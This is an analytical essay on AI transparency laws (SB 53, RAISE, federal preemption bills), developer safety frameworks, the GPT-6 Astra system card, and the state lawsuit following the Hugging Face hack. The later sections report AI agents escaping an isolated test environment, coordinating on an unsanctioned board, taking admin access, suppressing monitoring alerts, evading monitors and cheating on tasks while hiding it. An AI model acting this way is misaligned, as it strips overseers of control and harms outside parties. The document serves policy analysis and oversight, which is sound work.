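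Plural's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative record, shows that this happened late and quickly. The committee approved the bill on 16 July 2025, and the Assembly amended it on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September. After another committee hearing on 11 September, the Assembly passed the bill on 12 September and the Senate accepted the changes the next day. The committee warned in its analysis that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments were printed only late the week before.

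The committee said the thirteen changes were meant to address opposition concerns, but gave no specific reason for this one. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, three other business groups wanted amendments, and Anthropic supported it.

SB 53 includes a justification for secrecy because California's constitution requires one when a law limits public access to government records. The California Legislature found that these assessments might contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident" if the public saw it. That is plausible for an assessment that describes how a model got past its monitors. The argument is weaker for keeping the whole summary secret, since SB 53 already lets developers redact their published documents for public safety, and the legislature could have required a redacted public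 version of the summary too. Confidential filing might make developers more candid, but a developer that wants to disclose very little can do so either way.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both closely follow California's law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most pro-regulatory proposals failed, while modest ones "that mirror industrial practice have become law". That explains why all three laws require documents that the leading developers were already publishing in some form.

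New York requires developers to describe the same topics as California, but "in detail", so a one-line account of refusal training might satisfy California's law and fall short of New York's. Most companies will probably want a single framework for the whole country, so New York's wording may also determine what they publish in California. But "in detail" has no agreed meaning yet, and a developer could write at length about committees and thresholds and say very little about training.

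Illinois's yearly audit will let an outsider compare a developer's framework with what the company does, but the law does not add a requirement to publish how the developer built its mitigations.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it, and as of early December 2026 no federal statute did. The first big attempt at preemption failed on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

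The Trump administration then tried executive action, issuing an order on 11 December 2025 that directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a proposed statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act are invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state law. Federal pressure may still have an effect without a court ruling. Broadband Breakfast reports that Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker one in May, while lawsuits against the original act from the Justice Department and xAI were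 still undecided.

The first serious proposal in Congress was the Great American AI Act, a draft of June 2026. Its requirements for frontier developers "closely track" those of California, New York and Illinois, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override all three laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it would override so much state law.

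The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July, led by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets, so the word "new" does not appear to exempt existing laws.

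As a source of information about safety methods, the federal bill would be stronger than the state laws in some ways and weaker in one important way. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require a framework much like California's, but it also instructs a new Commerce Department official to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. That official could require developers to describe how they build mitigations, which no California agency can do under SB 53. The bill would also cover more companies. A developer with only $50 million in revenue over three years would count as large if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in that time, so a heavily funded start-up that has to give California only a one-page report would need a full framework. The penalty for breaking the bill's transparency rules would be up to $1 million per violation per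 day.

The weakness is in the redaction rule. Trahan's summary lists "risk-prevention mechanisms", alongside trade secrets and security, among the things developers may redact from transparency reports. SB 53 does not allow redaction on that ground. Read broadly, the "risk-prevention mechanisms" ground would let a developer redact its description of any mitigation, even when publishing it would not help an attacker.

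On 19 November, Trahan released a revised summary that replaced the override with "floor preemption", which would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. It isn't clear how a court would apply that test to disclosure. New York's requirement for detail could be stronger or weaker than the federal minimum, depending on the Commerce Department's rules. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say the new version would also extend disclosure and audits to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop the next models largely without people.

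Trahan had not published the full text by 29 November, and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), shows no action on the original version since it was introduced and referred to committee on the same day. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

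Panelists in Washington on 1 December were still far apart on federal preemption of state AI laws, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wanted one standard for all 50 states. Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, accepted a federal role on catastrophic risks that cross state lines but opposed a broad override of state laws. In the coming session, he plans to reintroduce his own bill, which would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

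## What the published reports say about mitigations

To comply with SB 53, Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a new framework and kept their older voluntary policy. Anyone who wants to know how either company limits the risk from a particular model now has to read the compliance framework, the voluntary policy and the model's system card.

### The compliance frameworks

According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it plans to comply with California's AI safety law, which it did on 19 December 2025. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. Anthropic sorts its models into tiers by ability in each area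 and explains its approach to mitigations.

Anthropic described the framework as an evolution of its existing practices. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has covered extreme risks since 2023 and remains in place as a voluntary policy. The company was also already publishing system cards.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the nonprofit watchdog the Midas Project, Gallagher argues that the split between Anthropic's compliance framework and its scaling policy is a way to keep the binding promises weak. She says the framework is much thinner, "defining risk tiers but attaching no binding mitigations". The scaling policy used to commit Anthropic to add a given safeguard when a model reached a given ability, or else pause. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026, and could do so without changing the compliance framework, which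 SB 53 obliges it to follow.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. The document serves as the company's frontier AI framework under California law and as the public summary of the safety framework that the EU's Code of Practice requires. OpenAI still calls its older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to serious risks.

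OpenAI's new framework has four risk categories: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines three tiers for each except manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it can handle better by monitoring models after release. A model reaches Tier 2 for CBRN if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats. It reaches Tier 3 if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without people.

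OpenAI's text does not assign mitigations to tiers, so moving a model from Tier 1 to Tier 2 for biology would not commit the company to any particular safeguard. In fewer than 200 words on mitigations, OpenAI promises to apply "appropriate safety mitigations" tailored to a model's abilities and not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The text never mentions training a model to refuse. It mentions classifiers once, as a tool for noticing that a released model needs further measures.

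OpenAI is more specific about preventing theft, listing encryption of model weights in storage and in transit, approval by several people for access, detailed logs, and limits on outgoing connections. An outsider could check these measures during an audit, but would struggle to check a promise of "appropriate" ones.

Companies have had a fuller template available from METR (2025), an organisation that tests frontier models. This example framework draws mainly on the Code of Practice and has a separate section on how effective mitigations are. OpenAI's framework has no such section, although the company writes that its evaluations help it assess its safeguards.

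OpenAI records results separately in a Model Report, which it treats as the same document as California's transparency report, and publishes "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting". The EU's Model Report goes to the AI Office while California's transparency report goes to the public, so it is unclear which parts the public can expect to see. In practice, the system card is the main place to find results.

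Gallagher's account of Google and xAI shows how much a developer's obligations depend on the wording of its commitments. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google commits to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on a hard reasoning test. Google told the Midas Project that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that it had run further safety evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is plausible but unproven.

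xAI made a promise with a number in it. Under its August 2025 framework, it could not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Anyone who could read the two documents could see the conflict.

### One system card on one risk

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, when it began releasing the model. Biological weapons are a useful test case because OpenAI treats Astra as "High" in that area under its Preparedness Framework. The definition of "High" is similar to that of Tier 2 in the compliance framework.

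The card has a separate section on safeguards. In several other parts, OpenAI also discusses how the model itself handles dangerous requests. The table applies the first three questions to four of these parts that bear on biological weapons.

| Part of the card | Which mitigation? | How did OpenAI build it? | What evidence is there that it works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety overview | Training against jailbreaks; a stricter refusal boundary for users flagged as high risk | "new robustness safety training techniques" | "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model |
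| Data and training | Data filtering; training the model to reason about safety rules | "filtered through our data processing pipeline" | None |
| Jailbreak tests | Trained refusals, with classifiers as a further layer | Training data that came partly from attacker models | Share of attacks refused; success over repeated attempts |
| Biological capability | Training to "refuse or safely complete some dual-use requests" | "our safety training" | Higher refusal rates than earlier models on some tests |

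Dual-use requests have both legitimate and harmful purposes. To "safely complete" one is to answer only as far as the developer considers harmless.

The only real design information in the overview is that OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more, and on a wider range of dual-use topics, when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk. Two people can therefore ask the same question about a virus and get different answers, and an outsider testing the model from an ordinary account would not discover this. The overview does not explain what gets a user flagged.

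The only purpose OpenAI gives for its data filtering is reducing personal information. It introduces that purpose with "including", so it may also have removed papers on dangerous pathogens. Astra scored 55.78% on 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, while 36 virologists averaged 22.1%. Whatever OpenAI filtered out, enough virology remained for the model to beat most specialists on this test, so its protection against misuse has to come from refusals and from the safeguards around the model.

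The jailbreak section comes closest to describing a safety method. OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of hostile prompts about biology, violence and cyberattacks, written by AI models tasked with getting past the refusals of earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This implies that OpenAI uses automated attackers to produce examples and then trains the model to withstand them. None of the four parts gives the number of examples, the reward or the stage of training.

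Holding one attacker's prompts out of training is good practice, because a model that had only memorised the attacks in its training data would do worse on prompts from a new source. The comparison with older models is weaker evidence, because the attackers designed the prompts to beat those models. OpenAI writes that the older models' lower scores are "expected". Astra also differs from its predecessors in many ways besides its refusal training, so the gap in their scores does not show how much that training contributed.

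A second test used attackers that adjust to each answer. OpenAI reports how often the model resists every one of a given number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, the model would resist all ten of ten attempts about 90% of the time, and all of a hundred about 37% of the time. A real attacker can keep trying, so this is the more useful measure for judging misuse. OpenAI calls Astra's improvement on this test "promising evidence", but the text does not break it down by risk.

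OpenAI ran both tests without its production classifiers. The results therefore show how strong the trained refusals are on their own.

The biological assessment contains evidence about refusals, though OpenAI presents it to show what Astra can do. Because a refusal can hide an ability, the company reports one score as measured and a second that counts every refusal or safe completion as correct.

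| Test | Questions | Expert threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |

The difference between the last two columns is a minimum refusal rate. On the tacit-knowledge test, which covers all five stages of creating a biological threat, that difference is 16 of the 60 questions. Astra answered 38 correctly and got the other 6 wrong. These figures do not show whether it refused the right questions. The 38 may all be ordinary laboratory questions that any biologist should be able to ask, or they may include some that a careful developer would want the model to decline.

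OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than earlier models across all topics combined, but it refused notably more on some of the biology tests. A biology student reading the card therefore can't tell whether Astra will be more or less likely than those models to help with coursework.

### How much of this the law produced

Much of the card follows OpenAI's practices from before SB 53. OpenAI writes that it counts refusals as correct "consistent with previous system cards" and that the tacit-knowledge result is similar to past models' results.

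*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compares the safety measures in the Code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. For most of the measures, it quotes relevant passages from at least five companies. A relevant passage is weak evidence that a company follows a measure, and Stelling, Yang and colleagues stress that their comparison is not a finding on legal compliance. But the paper came out in July 2025, before any of the duties applied, so it does show that companies were already writing about most of these subjects voluntarily.

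Some things in the Astra card could not have appeared in an OpenAI card from before 2026:

- results from GPT-Red, the company's automated attacker, whose evaluations OpenAI introduced in the GPT-5.6 card in mid-2026;
- three new tests of whether a model can help design a novel biological threat, which replace two that OpenAI is retiring.

OpenAI also presents the stricter refusals for flagged users as an addition. SB 53 does not require any of these additions. One would expect them from a company with a more capable model and better testing tools.

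The law requires large developers to summarise the steps they took under their framework for that model. The obvious way for OpenAI to do this would be to give the tier Astra reached in each category and the mitigations that followed, but Forlini found no mention of the tiers in the card.

SB 53 may still have affected what OpenAI published by making it harder for the company to stop publishing. Anthropic supported the law on the grounds that it keeps developers from quietly abandoning such practices as models improve and competition grows. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have published in 2026 without the law.

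### What scores for these documents measure

The most detailed scoring of safety frameworks comes from SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks, published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it gives a score, the passages behind it, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

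Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. If one company had full marks for audits and none for incident planning, and another had the reverse, each would score 50% on those two criteria and the ceiling would be 100%.

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling |
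|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Mitigations fall under risk treatment. The researchers wanted each company to pair a measurable level of risk with a measurable level of protection. For instance, a company could promise that once a model beats virologists on a set test, its safeguards will stop 99% of expert attacks. The researchers found that companies tended to promise to develop mitigations later, and that most companies described open research questions when discussing loss of control. They also criticised phrases such as "as appropriate", which leave the decision with the company. OpenAI's compliance framework, published five months later, uses "as appropriate" in its passage on mitigations.

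The benchmark is demanding, and one of its designers, Siméon Campos, also co-authored the study. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Other assessors could weight the criteria differently and score a company higher or lower, though publishing the reasoning for each score lets readers dispute particular judgements.

A score of 34% means that Anthropic's text met about a third of the benchmark's criteria, after weighting. It does not measure how well Anthropic's classifiers work. Stelling and colleagues list among their limitations that written commitments may not reflect practice, and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company would therefore score well for good promises even if it broke them, and badly if it never described its safeguards, however excellent they were. The scores also predate OpenAI's compliance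 framework, so they provide little evidence of how developers write when the text is legally binding.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) assesses what companies do as well as their policy documents. It credits OpenAI with strong external testing and Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and solid evaluations of whether its models scheme against their overseers. Its recommendations to Anthropic include replacing "qualitative thresholds with quantitative and risk-tied ones", reversing the change to the company's commitment to pause, and taking prevention as seriously as detection. Scores of this kind reflect evidence of testing, but assessors without access to a company cannot see safety methods it keeps private.

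### The complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project reads developers' documents to catch the companies breaking their own rules. In February 2026, it made its first complaint against OpenAI under SB 53, over the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released the model without those safeguards.

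According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI responded that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy, though the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests.

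Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous tasks, and argued that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The second complaint came in September and covered the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and Astra. OpenAI had its compliance framework by then, but Forlini reports that it had not published a tier for any of the three models in any category. The Midas Project mainly accused OpenAI of failing to publish a risk assessment for loss of control, which is not a category in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI responded that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through system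 cards and safety frameworks. It said the compliance framework explains how its existing practices fit the rules.

The complaint is weak on biology and cyberattacks. The Astra card has a long section on biological and chemical capabilities and a finding that Astra is "Critical" for cybersecurity, although Forlini writes that no section of the system cards corresponds to any of the four categories. "High" and "Critical" translate easily into Tiers 2 and 3. OpenAI also never expressly promised to publish the tiers, and it committed to using them only "where appropriate and practicable". It did not attach mitigations to each tier, though Forlini's article says it did.

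The complaint is stronger for loss of control. OpenAI writes in its framework that it currently estimates how severe and how probable this risk is, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. OpenAI could argue that the Astra card's chapters on alignment and on how easily people can monitor the model amount to that summary. But OpenAI draws no conclusion there in the framework's own terms, and the conclusion is not obvious. One mark of Tier 2 is that a model can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra could "sometimes evade our internal monitors" on certain sabotage tasks when testers instructed it to. A reader might call that Tier 2 or might decide that "sometimes" falls short of "reliably". OpenAI must have a view on this, but the public does not know it.

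Both disputes depend on facts that only OpenAI has. In February, the question was whether a model had an ability that OpenAI could measure only indirectly. In September, outsiders could see that the card gave no tiers, but they could not tell whether OpenAI had assigned them internally. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted this difficulty in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), warning that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

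In February, critics could cite a sentence in the Preparedness Framework that linked a rating to a safeguard. The framework OpenAI now designates under SB 53 contains no such link, so critics could not make the same complaint from that document alone. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law's minimum as "just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

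Precise promises have a drawback, though. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original scaling policy, says it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a slowdown while competitors carried on. He does not believe this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But the people under that pressure also run the tests, and a stricter trigger gives them more reason to hope for a low score. Ziosi lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make in implementing SB 53.

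## What incident reports and investigations have shown

Developers choose what to write about their safeguards in frameworks and system cards. They have less choice about what to disclose when a safeguard fails and outsiders notice, because they may have to report to a regulator and an attorney general can demand records. The best-documented case so far began in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face.

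### What developers must report, and how fast

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report "critical safety incidents" to Cal OES. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
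- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports, counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

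| | California (SB 53) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
| Recipient | Cal OES; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
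| Content | Date; why the event qualifies; a short, plain description; whether it involved internal use | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, model involved, response, and an analysis of the root cause |
| Follow-up | Amended report, if the developer chooses | Updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

A company can meet California's content requirements for an incident report in one paragraph. It could write that it lost control of a model during testing and that someone was hurt, without naming the controls that should have prevented this. The Code requires a root-cause analysis covering the inputs that led to the model's behaviour and any failure or circumvention of safety or security mitigations, so a signatory whose monitoring software missed an attack would have to tell the AI Office. But the signatory can leave this analysis out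 of its first report, and neither system requires developers to publish these reports.

### Who learned what about the Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in a supposedly isolated environment, according to City & State PA (2026). The models were running as agents, carrying out tasks on computers by themselves. They reached the internet and, from 11 to 13 July, attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data.

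Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and announced this on 21 July, a week after the attack ended.

According to The Indian Express, European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them "bilaterally" before going public. Anthropic had disclosed a day earlier that some of its Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". The companies' notice sounds more like a briefing than the incident report the Code describes, and the officials did not say whether OpenAI had filed one.

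California's law, SB 53, produced no report. The state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This follows from the law's definition, since nobody is known to have died or been injured and the damage was far from catastrophic. The closest fit is deception of the developer, which requires no injury, but the state would have had to find both that the agents deceived OpenAI and that this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

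The fullest public accounts of the incident came on 26 August, when OpenAI published a technical report and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own. By then OpenAI also faced state investigators. In August, a coalition of attorneys general told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in a letter that the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation the same month.

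California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The subpoena covered the Hugging Face incident and others involving OpenAI's models. A week before the subpoena, the company had disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Bonta sued on 16 November.

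### What came out about OpenAI's safeguards

The main new source is the state's lawsuit, the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", and OpenAI has not yet had to answer them in court. Together with the August reports and OpenAI's later disclosures, it adds several facts and allegations that the company's routine documents did not contain:

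- OpenAI says it became aware that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The state alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's systems.
- METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. About 700 of them joined the attack.
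- OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
- Agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems, according to the state.
- In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. In November, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both appear in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).
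- The state alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards in the models it releases but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" while experimenting with and training its models.

The last allegation matters most for anyone who relies on system cards. The trained refusals and classifiers that a card describes protect the public from people who misuse a released model. They may be missing from the version OpenAI runs on its own computers, so outsiders cannot rely on them for protection from that version.

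Developers have a good reason to remove safeguards in a test, because they can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. The EU's Code also calls for tests of a model's full abilities. But once the refusals are gone, safety depends entirely on the isolated environment and the monitoring. Before July, the public had little evidence of how strong either was at OpenAI. In its compliance framework, the company promises to limit outgoing connections as a defence against theft of the weights, but it does not explain how well those limits would hold against its own models.

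METR also reported that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. This suggests a problem in training as well as in containment, because reinforcement learning may favour agents that investigate the scoring. To test that explanation, outsiders would need to know what OpenAI rewarded during training and whether it penalised attempts to tamper with tests. The state's complaint describes models that cheat on tasks and hide it from monitors, but it doesn't describe the training that led to this behaviour.

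The October disclosure comes closer to SB 53's definition of a reportable incident than the Hugging Face attack does. The agents subverted their developer's monitoring by suppressing alerts, and they did so in internal use, not in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI might still argue that the agents used no deception, or that the episode did not show increased catastrophic risk. The public cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the episode to Cal OES, because incident reports are confidential.

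Incident evidence is biased because investigators look where something has gone wrong. The count of 80 losses of control also doesn't show how often they happen, because it comes without the total number of tests. If OpenAI ran 1,000 tests of this kind, it lost control in 8% of them, and if it ran a million, in 0.008%. The count also excludes times when monitoring caught an agent early, unless OpenAI classed those as losses of control too. The 80 are cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bonta blurred this distinction when he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

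The number of reported incidents also doesn't show which developers are safer. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI doing so. A company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that barely searches, and a company with poor monitoring might honestly report none. If regulators treat a high count as proof of bad safety work, developers will have a reason to search less thoroughly.

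A failure shows only that the measures together were not enough on one occasion. Only OpenAI could repeat the test with better monitoring to learn whether that change alone would have stopped the agents.

The early record also comes largely from OpenAI, the company under scrutiny. It decided what to announce on 21 July, and for the next five weeks its statements were the main source on what had happened inside its network. METR's report provided an independent check on the agents' behaviour, but METR titled it a "brief" investigation. The state, which calls OpenAI's statements "self-serving", is trying to win a case, and its own account leaves out the legitimate reasons for testing a model without safeguards. The basic facts of the attack are the safest to rely on because both sides agree on them.

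### Why the lawsuit rests on older laws

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the part of the Civil Code that allows public bodies to act against a public nuisance, a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. It does not cite SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* and IBTimes UK describe the same two claims.

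SB 53 might still enter the case indirectly. A practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law because it breaks another statute, so the state could argue that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition by violating SB 53. The introduction to the complaint does not mention SB 53, and neither do the CBS or Associated Press reports on the suit. The state does allege that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which SB 53 penalises if the developer is large and the policy is the framework it published under the law.

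The state bases its unfair-competition claim on OpenAI's public assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The state calls those assurances misleading. For this claim, it does not have to show that a catastrophic risk materialised or that the event met a reporting threshold. General assurances about safeguards are hard to enforce as promises under SB 53, but they can still expose a developer to a claim of deception.

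The nuisance claim concerns the testing itself. According to IBTimes UK's summary, California contends that unsafe tests expose companies, public bodies and ordinary people online to damage that outweighs the benefit to society.

The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total depends on how the court counts violations. Ten misleading statements would cost each defendant $25,000, but if the court counted each misled user as a violation, a million users would cost each defendant $2.5 billion. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation.

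OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that OpenAI also promised tighter controls on agents, more isolated test environments and more spending on stopping misbehaviour quickly.

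The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told investigators. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to detail all the incidents it knew about. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively and would continue to. If the state's account is right, the subpoenas have so far produced little about the design of OpenAI's safeguards, although they may have led to the admission about the 80 losses of control.

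No court has ruled on any of this. If the case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, the state could obtain internal records on monitoring and isolation that no disclosure law requires. Some could become public at trial, though a judge can seal trade secrets and details that would help attackers.

### Proposals to close the gap

OpenAI was the first major developer to ask California to change SB 53, a law it had opposed. It published its request on 21 August, five days before its technical report. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes three requested changes. The law would cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and developers would have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

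OpenAI wants a narrow definition of a serious incident, covering conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would qualify, and near misses might too because of the word "could". But the definition would not cover an agent that took over OpenAI's own systems or switched off its own monitoring, unless it also endangered someone else's data. Outsiders are least likely to discover these incidents on their own.

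Governor Newsom responded with an executive order on 18 September. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. He wanted companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". He also wanted a way to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. The order also covered outside evaluators and independent checks on safety frameworks. SB 1047, which he had vetoed, would have required outside audits and a shutdown capability.

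The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated the day it was due, and Newsom released it in Washington two days later. Its main proposals on incidents are to widen what developers must report and to cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency.

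A 48-hour deadline would have changed little in July, because OpenAI announced its role one day after it worked out that its agents were responsible. The delay came in the week before, when OpenAI didn't yet know this. A duty to monitor models under test, which OpenAI proposed, would address that delay more directly, provided somebody checks that the monitoring works.

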